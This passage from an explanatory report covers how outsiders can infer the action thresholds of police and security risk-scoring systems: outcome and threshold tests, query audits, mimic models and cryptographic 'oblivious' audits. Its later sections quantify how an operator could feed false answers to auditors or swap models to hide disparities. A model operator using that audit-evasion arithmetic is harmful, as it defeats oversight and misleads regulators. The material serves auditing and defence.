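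The model treats all harmless people alike, but some have files that keep them near the line and others never come close. Whatever the pattern, if 0.5% are above the line every month, the share who are above it at least once in 60 months must be between 0.5% and 30%. The upper limit is 60 times 0.5%, and reaching it would require that nobody was above the line in more than one month. A monthly count of 500 fits every row of the table, so to find out which row is closest to the truth, the auditor should ask how many different people were above the line over the whole period.

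### Rules that depend on past scores

How long a wrong score affects someone also depends on what the agency does once the score comes down again. With a threshold of 70, it could follow any of these rules:

- **Current score:** flag a person only in months when the score is 70 or more.
- **Highest score:** flag anyone who has ever scored 70 or more.
- **Delayed lifting:** flag a person at 70, and lift the flag only when the score falls below 60. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching on and off all the time.

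The table follows one person under each rule.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 65 | 72 | 66 | 62 | 57 | 65 |
| Current score | – | flag | – | – | – | – |
| Highest score | – | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Delayed lifting | – | flag | flag | flag | – | – |

It is reasonable to consider past scores, because someone who scored 95 last month and 69 this month may not have become harmless, and officers can't do much with a list that changes completely every few weeks. But under the highest-score rule, people leave the list only if they die or the agency deletes their files. With independent errors of 0.5% a month, the list would hold about 25,900 harmless people after five years, compared with about 500 under the current-score rule. Delayed lifting would do little harm if errors were independent, because most wrong scores would fall below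 60 the next month. It matters more when scores drift slowly and people spend months between 60 and 70.

An auditor with only one month of records can easily mistake either history-based rule for a fuzzy cutoff. In March, the agency might act on some people who score 66 and not on others because it strictly follows a rule about scores from earlier months. Without those earlier scores, the auditor could think officers were using their discretion.

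To tell the rules apart, the auditor needs each person's scores in order, under a code that stays the same from month to month, and the dates on which the agency raised and lifted each flag. The auditor can then compare people who score 65 now and have scored 70 or more before with people who score 65 now and haven't. Under the current-score rule, the two groups should face action equally often. If people with a higher past score face more action, the agency may be using past scores, or officers may be reacting to something else in those people's files. Comparing people whose highest past score was 69 with people whose highest was 70 gives stronger evidence, because the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

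If past scores do matter, the auditor can learn how by studying people whose scores have since fallen a long way. Under the highest-score rule, they keep their flags however low their scores fall. Under delayed lifting, they lose their flags once their scores fall below a second, lower threshold u, which the auditor can bracket in the same way as the main one. If H is the highest score at which the agency lifted a flag and L is the lowest score at which it left one in place, then H < u ≤ L. An agency might also let flags expire after a fixed time, such as a year, in which case all flags would last equally long, whatever happened to the scores.

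The records have to start early enough to explain the flag on the person in the table, who already has a score of 66 and a flag if they begin in March. The records also have to contain the scores as the system originally issued them. Some agencies overwrite the old score each month, which makes the test impossible. Others may recalculate past scores when they install a new model, so the records contain scores that no officer ever saw.

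The rule for lifting flags can keep people flagged under a threshold that no longer applies. Suppose the agency lowers its cutoff from 80 to 70 for a weekend. Under the current-score rule, the 929 people with scores in the 70s drop off the list when the cutoff returns to 80 on Monday. If the system instead stores each flag until the score falls below 60, all 929 stay on the list. An auditor arriving on Tuesday would find a cutoff of 80 in the settings and hundreds of flagged people with scores below it, with no override on file for any of them.

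## Inferring thresholds from outcomes when scores are withheld

Every method so far needs at least some people's scores. An agency may refuse to release any scores but still publish how often its actions turn out to be justified, such as the share of police searches that find drugs or weapons. Researchers use these figures to look for double standards in the decisions of police officers, judges and lenders. They estimate a threshold on risk, such as a 10% chance of finding something, rather than on a score.

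### Comparing success rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions about different groups succeed. For police searches, the measure is the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. If officers find contraband less often when they search Hispanic drivers than when they search white drivers, they may be searching Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence. A gap in search rates is harder to interpret, because one group might carry contraband more often.

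The outcome test can mislead. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows this with an invented example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell which drivers have the higher chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so they find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. The outcome test suggests that they use a lower threshold for Black drivers, but they use the same 10% threshold for everyone.

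Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Moving a threshold affects only the people near it, the marginal cases, but a hit rate averages over everyone above it. In the example nobody is near 10%, and officers would search the same people at any threshold from just over 1% up to 50%.

The same search and hit rates can even fit opposite kinds of bias. In another of their examples, officers search 71% of "red" drivers, with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of "blue" drivers, with a hit rate of 44%. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers would produce those figures. Thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue would also produce them if blue drivers' risks were more spread out, making it easier to tell the guilty from the innocent.

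*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) uses a more cautious rule. The rule indicates a lower standard for searching a group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband less often. If both rates are higher, the result is inconclusive. Applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022, the rule indicates discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. But it would give the wrong answer for the red and blue drivers when the blue threshold is 25%, so it still depends on an assumption about how risk is distributed in each group.

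Hit rates put an upper limit on the threshold. If officers judge risk accurately and search only people whose risk is at least t, the average risk of those people can't be below t. At the invented agency, 90 of the 1,089 people it acts on are real threats, so its risk threshold is at most 8.3%. That would refute a claim that it acts only on people who are more likely than not to be threats.

### The threshold test

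To get an estimate instead of a limit, Simoiu and her co-authors developed the threshold test, which estimates thresholds and distributions of risk together. For each traffic stop, the data give the driver's race r, the police department d, whether officers searched, and whether they found contraband. The test assumes that each stop works like this:

1. The driver has a risk p of carrying contraband, which the officer sees and the researcher doesn't. It comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The mean φ is the share of stopped drivers of that race in that department who carry contraband, and λ sets how tightly the risks cluster around the mean.
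2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the threshold for that race and department.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

These steps imply the two rates that the researcher can observe:

search rate = Pr(p ≥ t)

hit rate = average of p among drivers with p ≥ t.

Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (φ, λ and t) but only two observed rates. The red and blue drivers show what can go wrong. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that race and department make separate contributions to the distribution of risk:

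log(φ / (1 − φ)) = φ_r + φ_d

log λ = λ_r + λ_d.

If drivers stopped by one department carry contraband unusually often, the figure is assumed to rise by the same amount on the log scale for every race. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this assumption reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates.

The fitting is Bayesian. As in LoTTA, a computer draws thousands of combinations of values for the unknowns, and here each unknown has a broad prior. The priors also link the departments, so the estimate for a department with few stops moves towards the average.

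Beta distributions make this slow, because the computer has to recalculate both rates for every combination it tries. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replace them with what they call discriminant distributions. Suppose each person gives off a signal, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 for people without contraband and on δ for people with it. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If x is the signal at which the risk reaches t, and Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z, then

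search rate = (1 − φ) × Q(x) + φ × Q(x − δ)

hit rate = φ × Q(x − δ) / search rate.

Computers can evaluate these formulas quickly. On data from 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York, the formulas cut the time needed to analyse frisks from 5,977 seconds to 42. The thresholds from the faster and slower versions of the analysis had a correlation of 0.95.

### What the test found in police records

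Simoiu and colleagues applied the original test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14% to 16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3% to 10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5% to 8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11% to 16%) |

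By these estimates, officers needed less than half as much suspicion to search a Black or Hispanic driver as a white one. The outcome test would have shown only a three-point gap between Black and white drivers. It would also have suggested discrimination against Asian drivers, whose estimated threshold is close to that of white drivers.

The two tests give opposite results in Raleigh. Officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. The outcome test implies a lower search standard for white drivers because their hit rate was lower. The threshold test instead estimates a lower threshold for Black drivers, 6% compared with 9% for white drivers. Under its model, the higher hit rate for Black drivers comes from a small number of them at very high risk.

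Some independent evidence supports that explanation. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed 52% of the time. Simoiu and colleagues also argue that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research. This argument is weaker, because a test is meant to provide new evidence. Nobody knows the officers' real thresholds, so nobody can check which test is right.

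*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) compiles records of more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states and reports a similar pattern in the nine states with enough detail for the threshold test. The estimated thresholds were 20% for white drivers, 16% for Black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers. Hit rates were 28% for both white and Black drivers, so the outcome test would have indicated no discrimination against Black drivers.

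They also estimated thresholds before and after Colorado and Washington legalised marijuana. The average threshold fell for every group, although some of the drops could be due to chance. Officers may have had more time for doubtful cases, or may have kept searching people for a drug that was now legal.

All of this relies on records of people whom officers stopped but didn't search. An auditor has no such comparison group when an agency publishes only its actions. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel also lacked one when they studied New York officers' decisions to stop pedestrians, because nobody records the people whom officers ignore. They used census figures, assuming that officers were equally likely to meet anyone who lived in a precinct. From about 723,000 stops for suspected weapons, they estimated thresholds of about 6% for white people, 2% for Hispanic people and 1% for Black people.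 Halving or doubling the assumed share of white people barely changed the results.

### Testing the assumptions

The North Carolina model reproduces the observed search rates almost perfectly and the hit rates to within about three percentage points. This fit is weak evidence that the shape of the risk distribution is right, because different shapes can produce the same rates. The New York comparison is better evidence, since changing the family of distributions hardly changed the thresholds. But it isn't a very demanding check, because discriminant distributions can look a lot like beta distributions.

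The test also assumes that a department applies one threshold to everyone of the same race. Simoiu and colleagues simulated officers whose thresholds varied at random from stop to stop, with a standard deviation of up to five percentage points. The gaps between groups persisted. They also persisted in a similar simulation for New York, but the estimated thresholds fell steadily as the variation grew.

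The estimated threshold also depends on which searches the researcher counts. Some searches, such as those after an arrest, legally require less evidence than probable cause. When Simoiu and colleagues counted only searches that required probable cause, the threshold for white drivers rose from 15% to 40%, and the one for Black drivers from 7% to 8%. The gap remained, which supports their finding of discrimination. But such a large change in the estimate is a problem for an auditor who wants to know where a cutoff lies.

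Variation in thresholds is more likely to mislead when it correlates with race than when it is random. If officers search more readily at night and stop more Black drivers at night, Black drivers will appear to face a lower threshold even if officers treat everyone alike at any given hour. Simoiu and colleagues split the data by year, time of day, age and gender, and found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in every case. They also replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season, and found little difference in thresholds, as expected.

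The police didn't record the suspected offence, so researchers couldn't check it. Officers might accept weaker evidence when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana, and might suspect cocaine more often in some groups. Threat scores raise the same difficulty. An agency could reasonably act on a 5% risk of a bombing but ignore a 5% risk of a fist fight, and groups suspected of different kinds of violence would then seem to face different thresholds.

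Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2022), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, raise the more basic objection that an outcome test can mislead even a researcher who knows the outcomes of marginal cases perfectly. Suppose a judge deciding bail releases defendants with jobs if their risk of misconduct is at most 30%, and those without jobs if it is at most 20%, regardless of race. If the marginal white defendants have jobs and the marginal Black defendants don't, the marginal white defendants will commit misconduct more often, and the test will wrongly indicate bias against Black defendants.

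Canay and colleagues prove that a marginal outcome test can miss real bias or get its direction wrong, and that other factors in a judge's decisions can cause this even when they are unrelated to race. The test is valid if each judge applies a single cutoff to everyone in a group. Canay and colleagues direct their criticism at a 2018 study of bail judges by Arnold and colleagues, who later changed their definition of bias. Hull, in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends a narrower conclusion. He argues that if marginal outcomes differ by race, the researcher can conclude that the judge does not rank people by an accurate prediction of the outcome. The test does not show whether the judge uses separate cutoffs or predicts badly.

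### From officers to scoring systems

These studies all test human decisions rather than scoring systems. The method suits scoring systems better in one respect, because the rule "act if the score is at least 70" is a single cutoff, provided that staff follow it. It is also a single cutoff on risk if people with the same score carry the same risk. When they don't, as with men and women who score seven on COMPAS, the test will show two risk thresholds although there is only one score threshold. Because the test infers thresholds on risk rather than on scores, it could also reveal group thresholds that an agency has disguised by adjusting the scores.

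The auditor also has to convert the risk threshold from the test into a score, which requires a table of how often people at each score turn out to be threats. Without that table, the auditor can't tell whether a risk threshold of 10% corresponds to a score of 70 or 80.

Finally, the test needs many places to compare, and a national agency with one list has only one. The auditor then has two rates and three unknowns, so one unknown has to come from elsewhere. Suppose an independent study puts the base rate φ at 0.1%. The invented agency acts on 1.089% of people and has a hit rate of 8.3%. Solving the discriminant formulas gives x = 2.33 and δ = 3.61, and the risk at the cutoff is

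t = 1 / [1 + ((1 − φ) / φ) × exp(δ²/2 − δx)] ≈ 0.7%.

If the agency really acted at 80, it would act on about 160 people with a hit rate of 37.5%, and the same calculation would give a risk threshold of about 10%. The two policies are easy to tell apart, but the exact figures depend on the assumed bell curves. At 80 the formulas give a δ of 3.34 instead of 3.61, although the same model produced both sets of numbers. The assumed shape is therefore somewhat wrong for this agency, and an auditor with data from only one cutoff couldn't detect the error.

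A cruder check needs no assumption about shape. If 37.5% of people who score 80 or above are real threats, according to the agency's own validation report, but only 8.3% of the people the agency acts on are, it is probably acting on people who score below 80. The auditor would still have to consider whether the model had become less accurate, or whether many of the actions had nothing to do with the score.

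A change of cutoff gives more precise information about the risk at the threshold. If an agency lowers its cutoff from 80 to 70, and 3.2% of the people this adds are real threats, then the risk must be at least 3.2% at the old cutoff and at most 3.2% at the new one, assuming that risk rises with the score. Researchers can compare strict and lenient judges in the same way if a court assigns cases at random and the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would.

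Researchers who study policing make a similar comparison between daylight and darkness. Officers find it harder to see a driver's race after dark, while the drivers' risks shouldn't change abruptly at twilight. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) describes this reasoning as a complement to the threshold test and treats a change in thresholds between daylight and darkness as evidence of bias.

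### When outcomes are missing or unreliable

A search shows whether the driver was carrying contraband. Few actions against suspected threats settle the question so clearly.

Researchers who study searches see outcomes only for the people officers searched. Detention reverses this. It keeps people from committing the predicted crime, so the auditor sees outcomes only for those the agency left alone. Their average risk is a lower limit on the threshold, but it is usually too low to be useful. At the invented agency, 10 of the 98,911 people below the cutoff are real threats, so the auditor would learn only that the risk threshold is above 0.01%.

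Less drastic actions can also prevent the outcome. Suppose the invented agency sends officers to visit the 1,089 people, and the visits stop half of the 90 real threats from becoming violent. The hit rate falls from 8.3% to 4.1%, so the threshold looks lower than it is. To measure this effect, the agency would have to leave a random sample of people above the cutoff unvisited. That may be acceptable when the benefit of a visit is uncertain, but it is hard to justify when officers expect an attack.

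An agency's visits can also create the offence records used to measure outcomes. Officers who visit someone may find drugs or notice a breach of probation. If they record an offence for one in ten of the 999 harmless people they visit, and the agency counts these as hits, the hit rate rises to about 17% and the agency appears far more selective than it is. An auditor can reduce this problem by counting only events that would come to light without a visit, such as shootings that hospitals report, but the count will still miss unsolved crimes. Canay and colleagues point out that experienced offenders may be better at avoiding detection, in which case the measured outcome understates their risk.

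After a lethal strike, nobody can observe what the person would have done. The only record may be the military's own classification of the dead, based on the same intelligence that went into the score. If it classifies everyone it kills as a militant, the recorded hit rate is 100% at any threshold. The reported 90% accuracy of Lavender's lists likewise came from a check by the army's intelligence staff. Independent investigators might establish whether a dead man belonged to an armed group, but membership doesn't show how much danger he posed. To estimate a rate, they would also have to identify enough of the dead without favouring the well-documented cases.

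## Testing the system with chosen inputs

An auditor who can run the scoring system can see what it recommends without past records or outcomes. In a query audit, the auditor makes up a person's file, submits it, and records the score or recommendation. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compare this to older studies of discrimination. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African American-sounding names.

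Software is easier to test this way than employers are. The auditor can submit thousands of files in an afternoon without needing the code, and can repeat the same test after the operator installs a new model. The method works the same way for machine learning, points scales and handwritten rules, at least while the operator is honest.

### Seven queries

If the auditor can build profiles with every whole-number score from 0 to 100, and the software recommends action at or above a fixed cutoff, seven queries are always enough to find the cutoff. It could be any of the 101 scores, or the software might never recommend action, which makes 102 possibilities. Each well-chosen query rules out about half of those that remain, so seven queries can distinguish up to 2⁷, or 128, possibilities.

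| Query | Score of the profile | Recommendation | Cutoffs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No action | 51 to 100, or none |
| 2 | 75 | Action | 51 to 75 |
| 3 | 63 | No action | 64 to 75 |
| 4 | 69 | No action | 70 to 75 |
| 5 | 72 | Action | 70 to 72 |
| 6 | 71 | Action | 70 or 71 |
| 7 | 70 | Action | 70 |

Checking a stated cutoff of 80 takes two queries, one at 79 and one at 80. If the software recommends action at 79, the stated cutoff is wrong.

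An auditor can rarely change the score of a real file in such small steps. If adding one weapons arrest takes a profile from 66 to 74 and changes the recommendation, the auditor knows only that the cutoff is between 67 and 74, inclusive. Some systems also return the recommendation without the score. The auditor can then find out that, say, a sixth arrest changes the recommendation for a man of 30, but not what his score is at that point.

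### Where the search goes wrong

A single wrong answer rules out the true cutoff for good, so the search ends in the wrong place. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises that to 94%, but takes 35 queries. Repetition doesn't help if the system makes the same mistake every time. If the cutoff is fuzzy and the rate of action rises only from 20% to 40% across it, five repetitions are far too few, because testing even one candidate cutoff takes about 81 cases on each side.

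Having many input variables is a bigger problem. Seven queries locate the cutoff for only one series of profiles, and the agency may use a different cutoff for teenagers or for a particular district. With 20 yes-or-no facts that might matter, there are about a million combinations, and searching each one would take over seven million queries. The score may also fall where the auditor expects it to rise, for instance if a model treats a long record differently in an old man than in a young one. The auditor should check that scores increase along the series before relying on the halving method.

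History-dependent rules can mislead an auditor who keeps editing the same test file. Suppose the agency flags anyone who has ever scored 70 or more. The file gets no flag at 50 and a flag at 75, which it then keeps whatever its score. The auditor tries 63, 57, 54, 52 and 51, sees a flag each time, and reports a cutoff of 51. Using a new file for each query avoids this mistake, but the auditor then can't detect the rule, because a new file has no earlier scores. To find it, the auditor has to submit a sequence of scores for the same file, such as 72 followed by 65.

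A quota rule is similarly hard to test, because whether a profile makes the list depends on everyone else's scores. A test system that contains only the auditor's profiles has a different cutoff from the live one, and adding invented people to the live list would push real people off it.

### How many queries it takes to find an exception

An auditor who doesn't know which facts trigger a special rule can submit profiles at random and look for a recommendation that doesn't fit the stated policy. If the rule changes the recommendation for a share p of profiles, the chance that n random queries all miss it is

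(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A rule that affects one profile in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 random queries to catch. Conversely, if 1,000 random queries find no exception, the auditor can be 95% confident that any exception affects less than about 0.3% of profiles. At the invented agency, such an exception could still affect up to about 300 people.

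Only profiles whose recommendation changes count towards p. Suppose the agency lowers its cutoff from 70 to 60 in one district that contains 1% of the people it scores. A profile from that district with a score of 30 gets the same answer either way, so testing it doesn't reveal the change. If 2% of people in every district score in the 60s, the exception affects one person in 5,000, and the auditor needs about 15,000 random queries. But if the auditor submits only profiles that score in the 60s, one in 100 is affected and about 300 queries are enough. This reduction depends on guessing correctly where the exception lies, and on the test profiles resembling real people.

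Random queries cannot rule out an exception unless they cover every possible input. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about proving the absence of misconduct. An auditor with white-box access could look directly for a rule that creates an exception.

### Copying the score from existing records

Many agencies refuse to let outsiders submit anything. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for that situation. It requires a set of real records with their scores and outcomes, and it has two parts:

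1. Train a transparent "mimic" model to predict the scores from the facts in the records. The auditor can then read off how much each fact adds to the score.
2. Train a second model of the same type to predict the outcomes, and compare the two. If a fact adds much more to the score than to the actual risk, that is a reason to investigate.

The models are sums of separate curves:

prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

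where each hᵢ is the contribution of one fact, such as age, and each hᵢⱼ is an extra contribution from a pair of facts. (For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds.) Because everything is added up, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and plot the difference.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a rule they already knew. The rule was designed to score New York police stops for weapon possession, with three points for a suspicious object, one for a bulge in clothing, and one for the sight or sound of criminal activity. Using 126,457 stops, each with 40 recorded facts, the mimic model recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to everything else.

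They then examined Chicago's Strategic Subject List. The released data contained 16 facts about each person, and the police said their statistical model used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the other eight, which included race and sex. This supports what the police said about their inputs. It doesn't show that the list affected racial groups equally, because a model that leaves out race can still use arrest records, which can differ by race.

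Tan and colleagues also found that the actual rate of involvement in shootings hardly rose with the score up to about 350, then climbed steeply. The police had linked "heightened scrutiny" to scores over 250, so apparently many people above 250 were little riskier than people below it. This is a good argument against acting at 250, but it isn't evidence of the score at which the police did act.

The mimic model can't supply that evidence either, because it learns only from scores, which don't depend on the cutoff. A copy trained on recommendations would reflect the cutoff, but only approximately. Even when predicting scores, the Chicago copies were typically off by 14 to 17 points on a scale of 0 to 500, enough to put people near any cutoff on the wrong side of it.

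The copies of COMPAS were less accurate, typically off by about two points on its scale of 1 to 10. More complex models did no better, which suggested that the public data lacked some of the tool's inputs. Tan and colleagues tested this by checking whether the mimic model and the outcome model made their biggest errors on the same people, as they would if both lacked an important fact. The errors were weakly but clearly correlated for COMPAS and almost uncorrelated for Chicago.

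A copy is most useful to an auditor who can also submit queries. It shows which facts raise the score, so the auditor can build profiles that score close to a suspected cutoff.

### Operators who treat auditors differently

A query audit reflects how an AI system would behave in practice only if the operator runs the same system for the auditor as for everyone else, though Cen and Alur write that such audits are guaranteed to reflect it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements that came up, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than users did.

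Researchers have worked out how much an operator could hide this way, mostly for audits of group disparity, which is the difference between the share of one group that the system selects and the share of another. Their results also apply to thresholds, with some changes.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider an operator who answers honestly but switches to another model after the audit. The new model has to give the same answers on the profiles the auditor tested, in case the auditor checks again. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the operator could switch to.

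Whether an audit can achieve this depends on what models are possible. If the auditor knows that the agency applies one cutoff to a known score, two answers are enough. No action at 69 and action at 70 together fix the whole rule, and any change to the cutoff would contradict one of them. Knowledge of the model can also save queries. To measure a disparity to within one percentage point, random sampling takes on the order of 10,000 queries. Under favourable conditions, learning a linear rule with 20 inputs takes on the order of 100. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

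If a model is flexible enough to give any pattern of answers, its answer for one profile carries no information about its answer for the next. Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that no strategy for choosing queries can then beat random sampling. Large machine-learning models come close to this flexibility. So does a simple points scale with a secret list of exceptions, because the operator can add any name to the list.

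Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much disparity such an operator can always add afterwards. If the auditor checks B records, it is at least

(N − B) / s_max,

where s_max is the size of the larger group and N is the number of people whose recommendations the operator would have to switch to make the disparity as large as possible. Say the invented agency covers two districts of 50,000 people and flags about the same number in each. The worst it could do is flag everyone in one district and nobody in the other, so N is about 50,000. After an audit of 10,000 records, it could still add 80 percentage points. To get the figure down to one point, the auditor would have to check about 49,500 records.

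This is a worst case, and an agency that flagged 40,000 more people would have trouble hiding it. If the auditor can also verify that the monthly total stays at 1,089, the disparity can't exceed 2.2 points, even if all 1,089 people live in one district. A trustworthy total can therefore constrain the operator more than thousands of queries. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, which can't produce every pattern of answers, operators could add less disparity than the formula gives, and less still when the auditor concentrated on records near the cutoff instead of choosing at random.

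### False answers during the audit

An operator can also give false answers during an audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is easier because regulators usually have to announce their audits. The auditor's main defence is to know some of the right answers in advance. The paper proves that this defence fails if the operator knows what the auditor expects, because the operator can then always find answers that look both fair and honest.

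One recommended check is for auditors to keep a private set of cases with known outcomes, and suspect manipulation if the system gets too many of them wrong. But unmanipulated models make mistakes too, so an operator can pass off false answers as ordinary errors. In tests on employment records and photographs of celebrities, an operator could often conceal a disparity of 10 to 20 percentage points. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the hidden disparity in only one task, recognising whether someone was smiling, where unmanipulated models make few mistakes.

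Predicting violence is much harder than recognising a smile, so this defence would be weak for threat scores. It works better for a published points scale, because the auditor can calculate every test profile's correct score by hand.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose queries that compare members of different groups instead of examining one profile at a time. Their method tolerates some false answers, but only if the operator has less than a one-half chance of altering any given comparison. An operator trying to hide a particular fact could exceed that limit.

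An operator may need to falsify only a few answers to hide a disparity from an auditor. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper shows that hiding a disparity that exceeds the permitted level by x requires altering at least x × n_min answers, where n_min is the number of profiles from the smaller group. With 400 profiles split evenly between two groups, each altered answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so two altered answers can hide a disparity that is one percentage point above the permitted level (x = 0.01).

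The auditor can mix in some profiles whose true answers are already known, called canaries. If the operator alters m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ,

where q is the chance that the operator fails to recognise a canary. Even if the operator never recognises one, five canaries would catch two altered answers in 400 only 2.5% of the time.

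A false cutoff is easier to expose than a small disparity. An operator hiding a small disparity can choose which answers to alter, but one who acts on scores of 70 and above while claiming a cutoff of 80 has to give a false answer for every profile that scores in the 70s. One reliable record of a real recommendation at 73 would contradict that claim. The prisoner who learned of PATTERN's unpublished cutoff had that kind of evidence in his own risk level.

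### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper offers an "oblivious" audit, in which the operator doesn't know which profiles count. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of candidate profiles.
2. The operator runs its system on all of them, stores the answers in a table, and gives the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, so that it can't change the answers later without detection.
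3. The auditor picks a random sample and reads only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one. The auditor writes a list of zeros with a single one at the position of the wanted entry, then encrypts it. The operator's computer multiplies its table by the encrypted list and returns the result, which is still encrypted. When the auditor decrypts it, everything multiplied by zero has dropped out. (The real protocol arranges the table in rows and columns to save work.)

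Retrieval took about a millisecond per query for a table of 128 kibibytes and 3.6 seconds for one of 8 gibibytes. Yes-or-no recommendations for all of the invented agency's 100,000 people would fit in about 12 kibibytes, so reading 400 of them should take less than a second after the initial setup. The operator also has to run the system on every candidate, which takes more computation than the retrieval. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

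In one test, Godinot and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data, which had a racial gap of 16.4 percentage points, and supposed that the operator wanted to hide half of that gap. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 records, the operator would need to give 39 false answers, and an auditor with 50 canaries would catch the operator 68% of the time. With the oblivious audit, they estimated that the operator would need 156 false answers among 2,778 candidates and would be caught 90% of the time.

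That comparison overstates the gain in detection. Erasing the whole gap takes 156 altered answers, and the comparison uses that figure because the formula for guaranteeing an 80% chance of passing gives a higher number. An operator who hid only half of the gap would alter about 78 answers, the same 2.8% as in the ordinary audit, and the canaries would catch it no more often. But without knowing the sample, the operator would pass only about half the time, whereas in an ordinary audit it could make sure of passing.

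The protocol also works poorly when one group is small. In a data set where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, 50 canaries caught the operator less than 3% of the time.

Several requirements would be hard to meet in security work. The auditor must be able to compel the operator to take part, and the candidates must resemble the people the system scores. The canaries also need answers from a source the operator doesn't control. Godinot and colleagues suggest using a company's public interface, but a police force or army seldom has one, so the auditor would need real recommendations from leaked files, court cases or the people concerned. The operator can still alter answers across the whole table before the digest is made, because the digest only proves that the answers didn't change afterwards. Checking that they match live decisions requires other kinds of proof.

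### From a recommendation to a person

Even if the operator answers honestly, the auditor learns only what the system recommends, not how people act on it. In the hiring study, employers believed the invented applicants were real and could call them back, so the researchers saw what the employers did. An auditor of threat scores can't safely do the same, because an invented file in a live police system could send armed officers to a real address. The auditor will therefore normally work with a test copy, where nobody acts on the result.

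The test copy may have a different threshold setting from the live system. Staff may also depart from the system's recommendations, as ICE supervisors did when they overrode a quarter of those made by the detention tool in February 2013. If the invented agency's software recommends action at 80 but its officers routinely act at 70, the result of every query will match the official cutoff, even though officers will also visit the 929 people who score in the 70s.

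## What inspection of the model can show

An agency could hand over its whole scoring model without revealing its threshold. The model's parameters are the fixed numbers that turn a person's file into a score, such as the weight on each arrest. If the agency keeps the threshold in a settings file, a table of score bands or an order to staff, the parameters don't contain it, so they would be the same whether the agency acted at a score of 70 or 80.

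*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) trains a single model to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, then works out the best cutoff for each of three decision makers who weigh wrongful detention and wrongful release differently. The cutoffs are risks of 50%, 85% and 15%. All three decision makers would use the same parameters, so an inspector with only the parameters couldn't tell which of them was using the model.

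### What else the inspector needs

To follow a file all the way to a recommendation, the inspector also needs:

- **The input processing**, which turns raw records into the model's inputs. If this code starts counting dropped charges as arrests, scores rise although the model stays the same.
- **The calibration step**, which converts the model's raw output into the score on file. Adding ten points here has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by ten.
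- **The band table**, if rules for action depend on bands.
- **The settings**, including any that differ between districts.
- **The calling code**, which reads the score and compares it with the threshold. It shows whether past scores matter, whether anyone is exempt, and whether the rule is "70 or more" or "more than 70". At the invented agency, that last difference affects the 93 people who score exactly 70.

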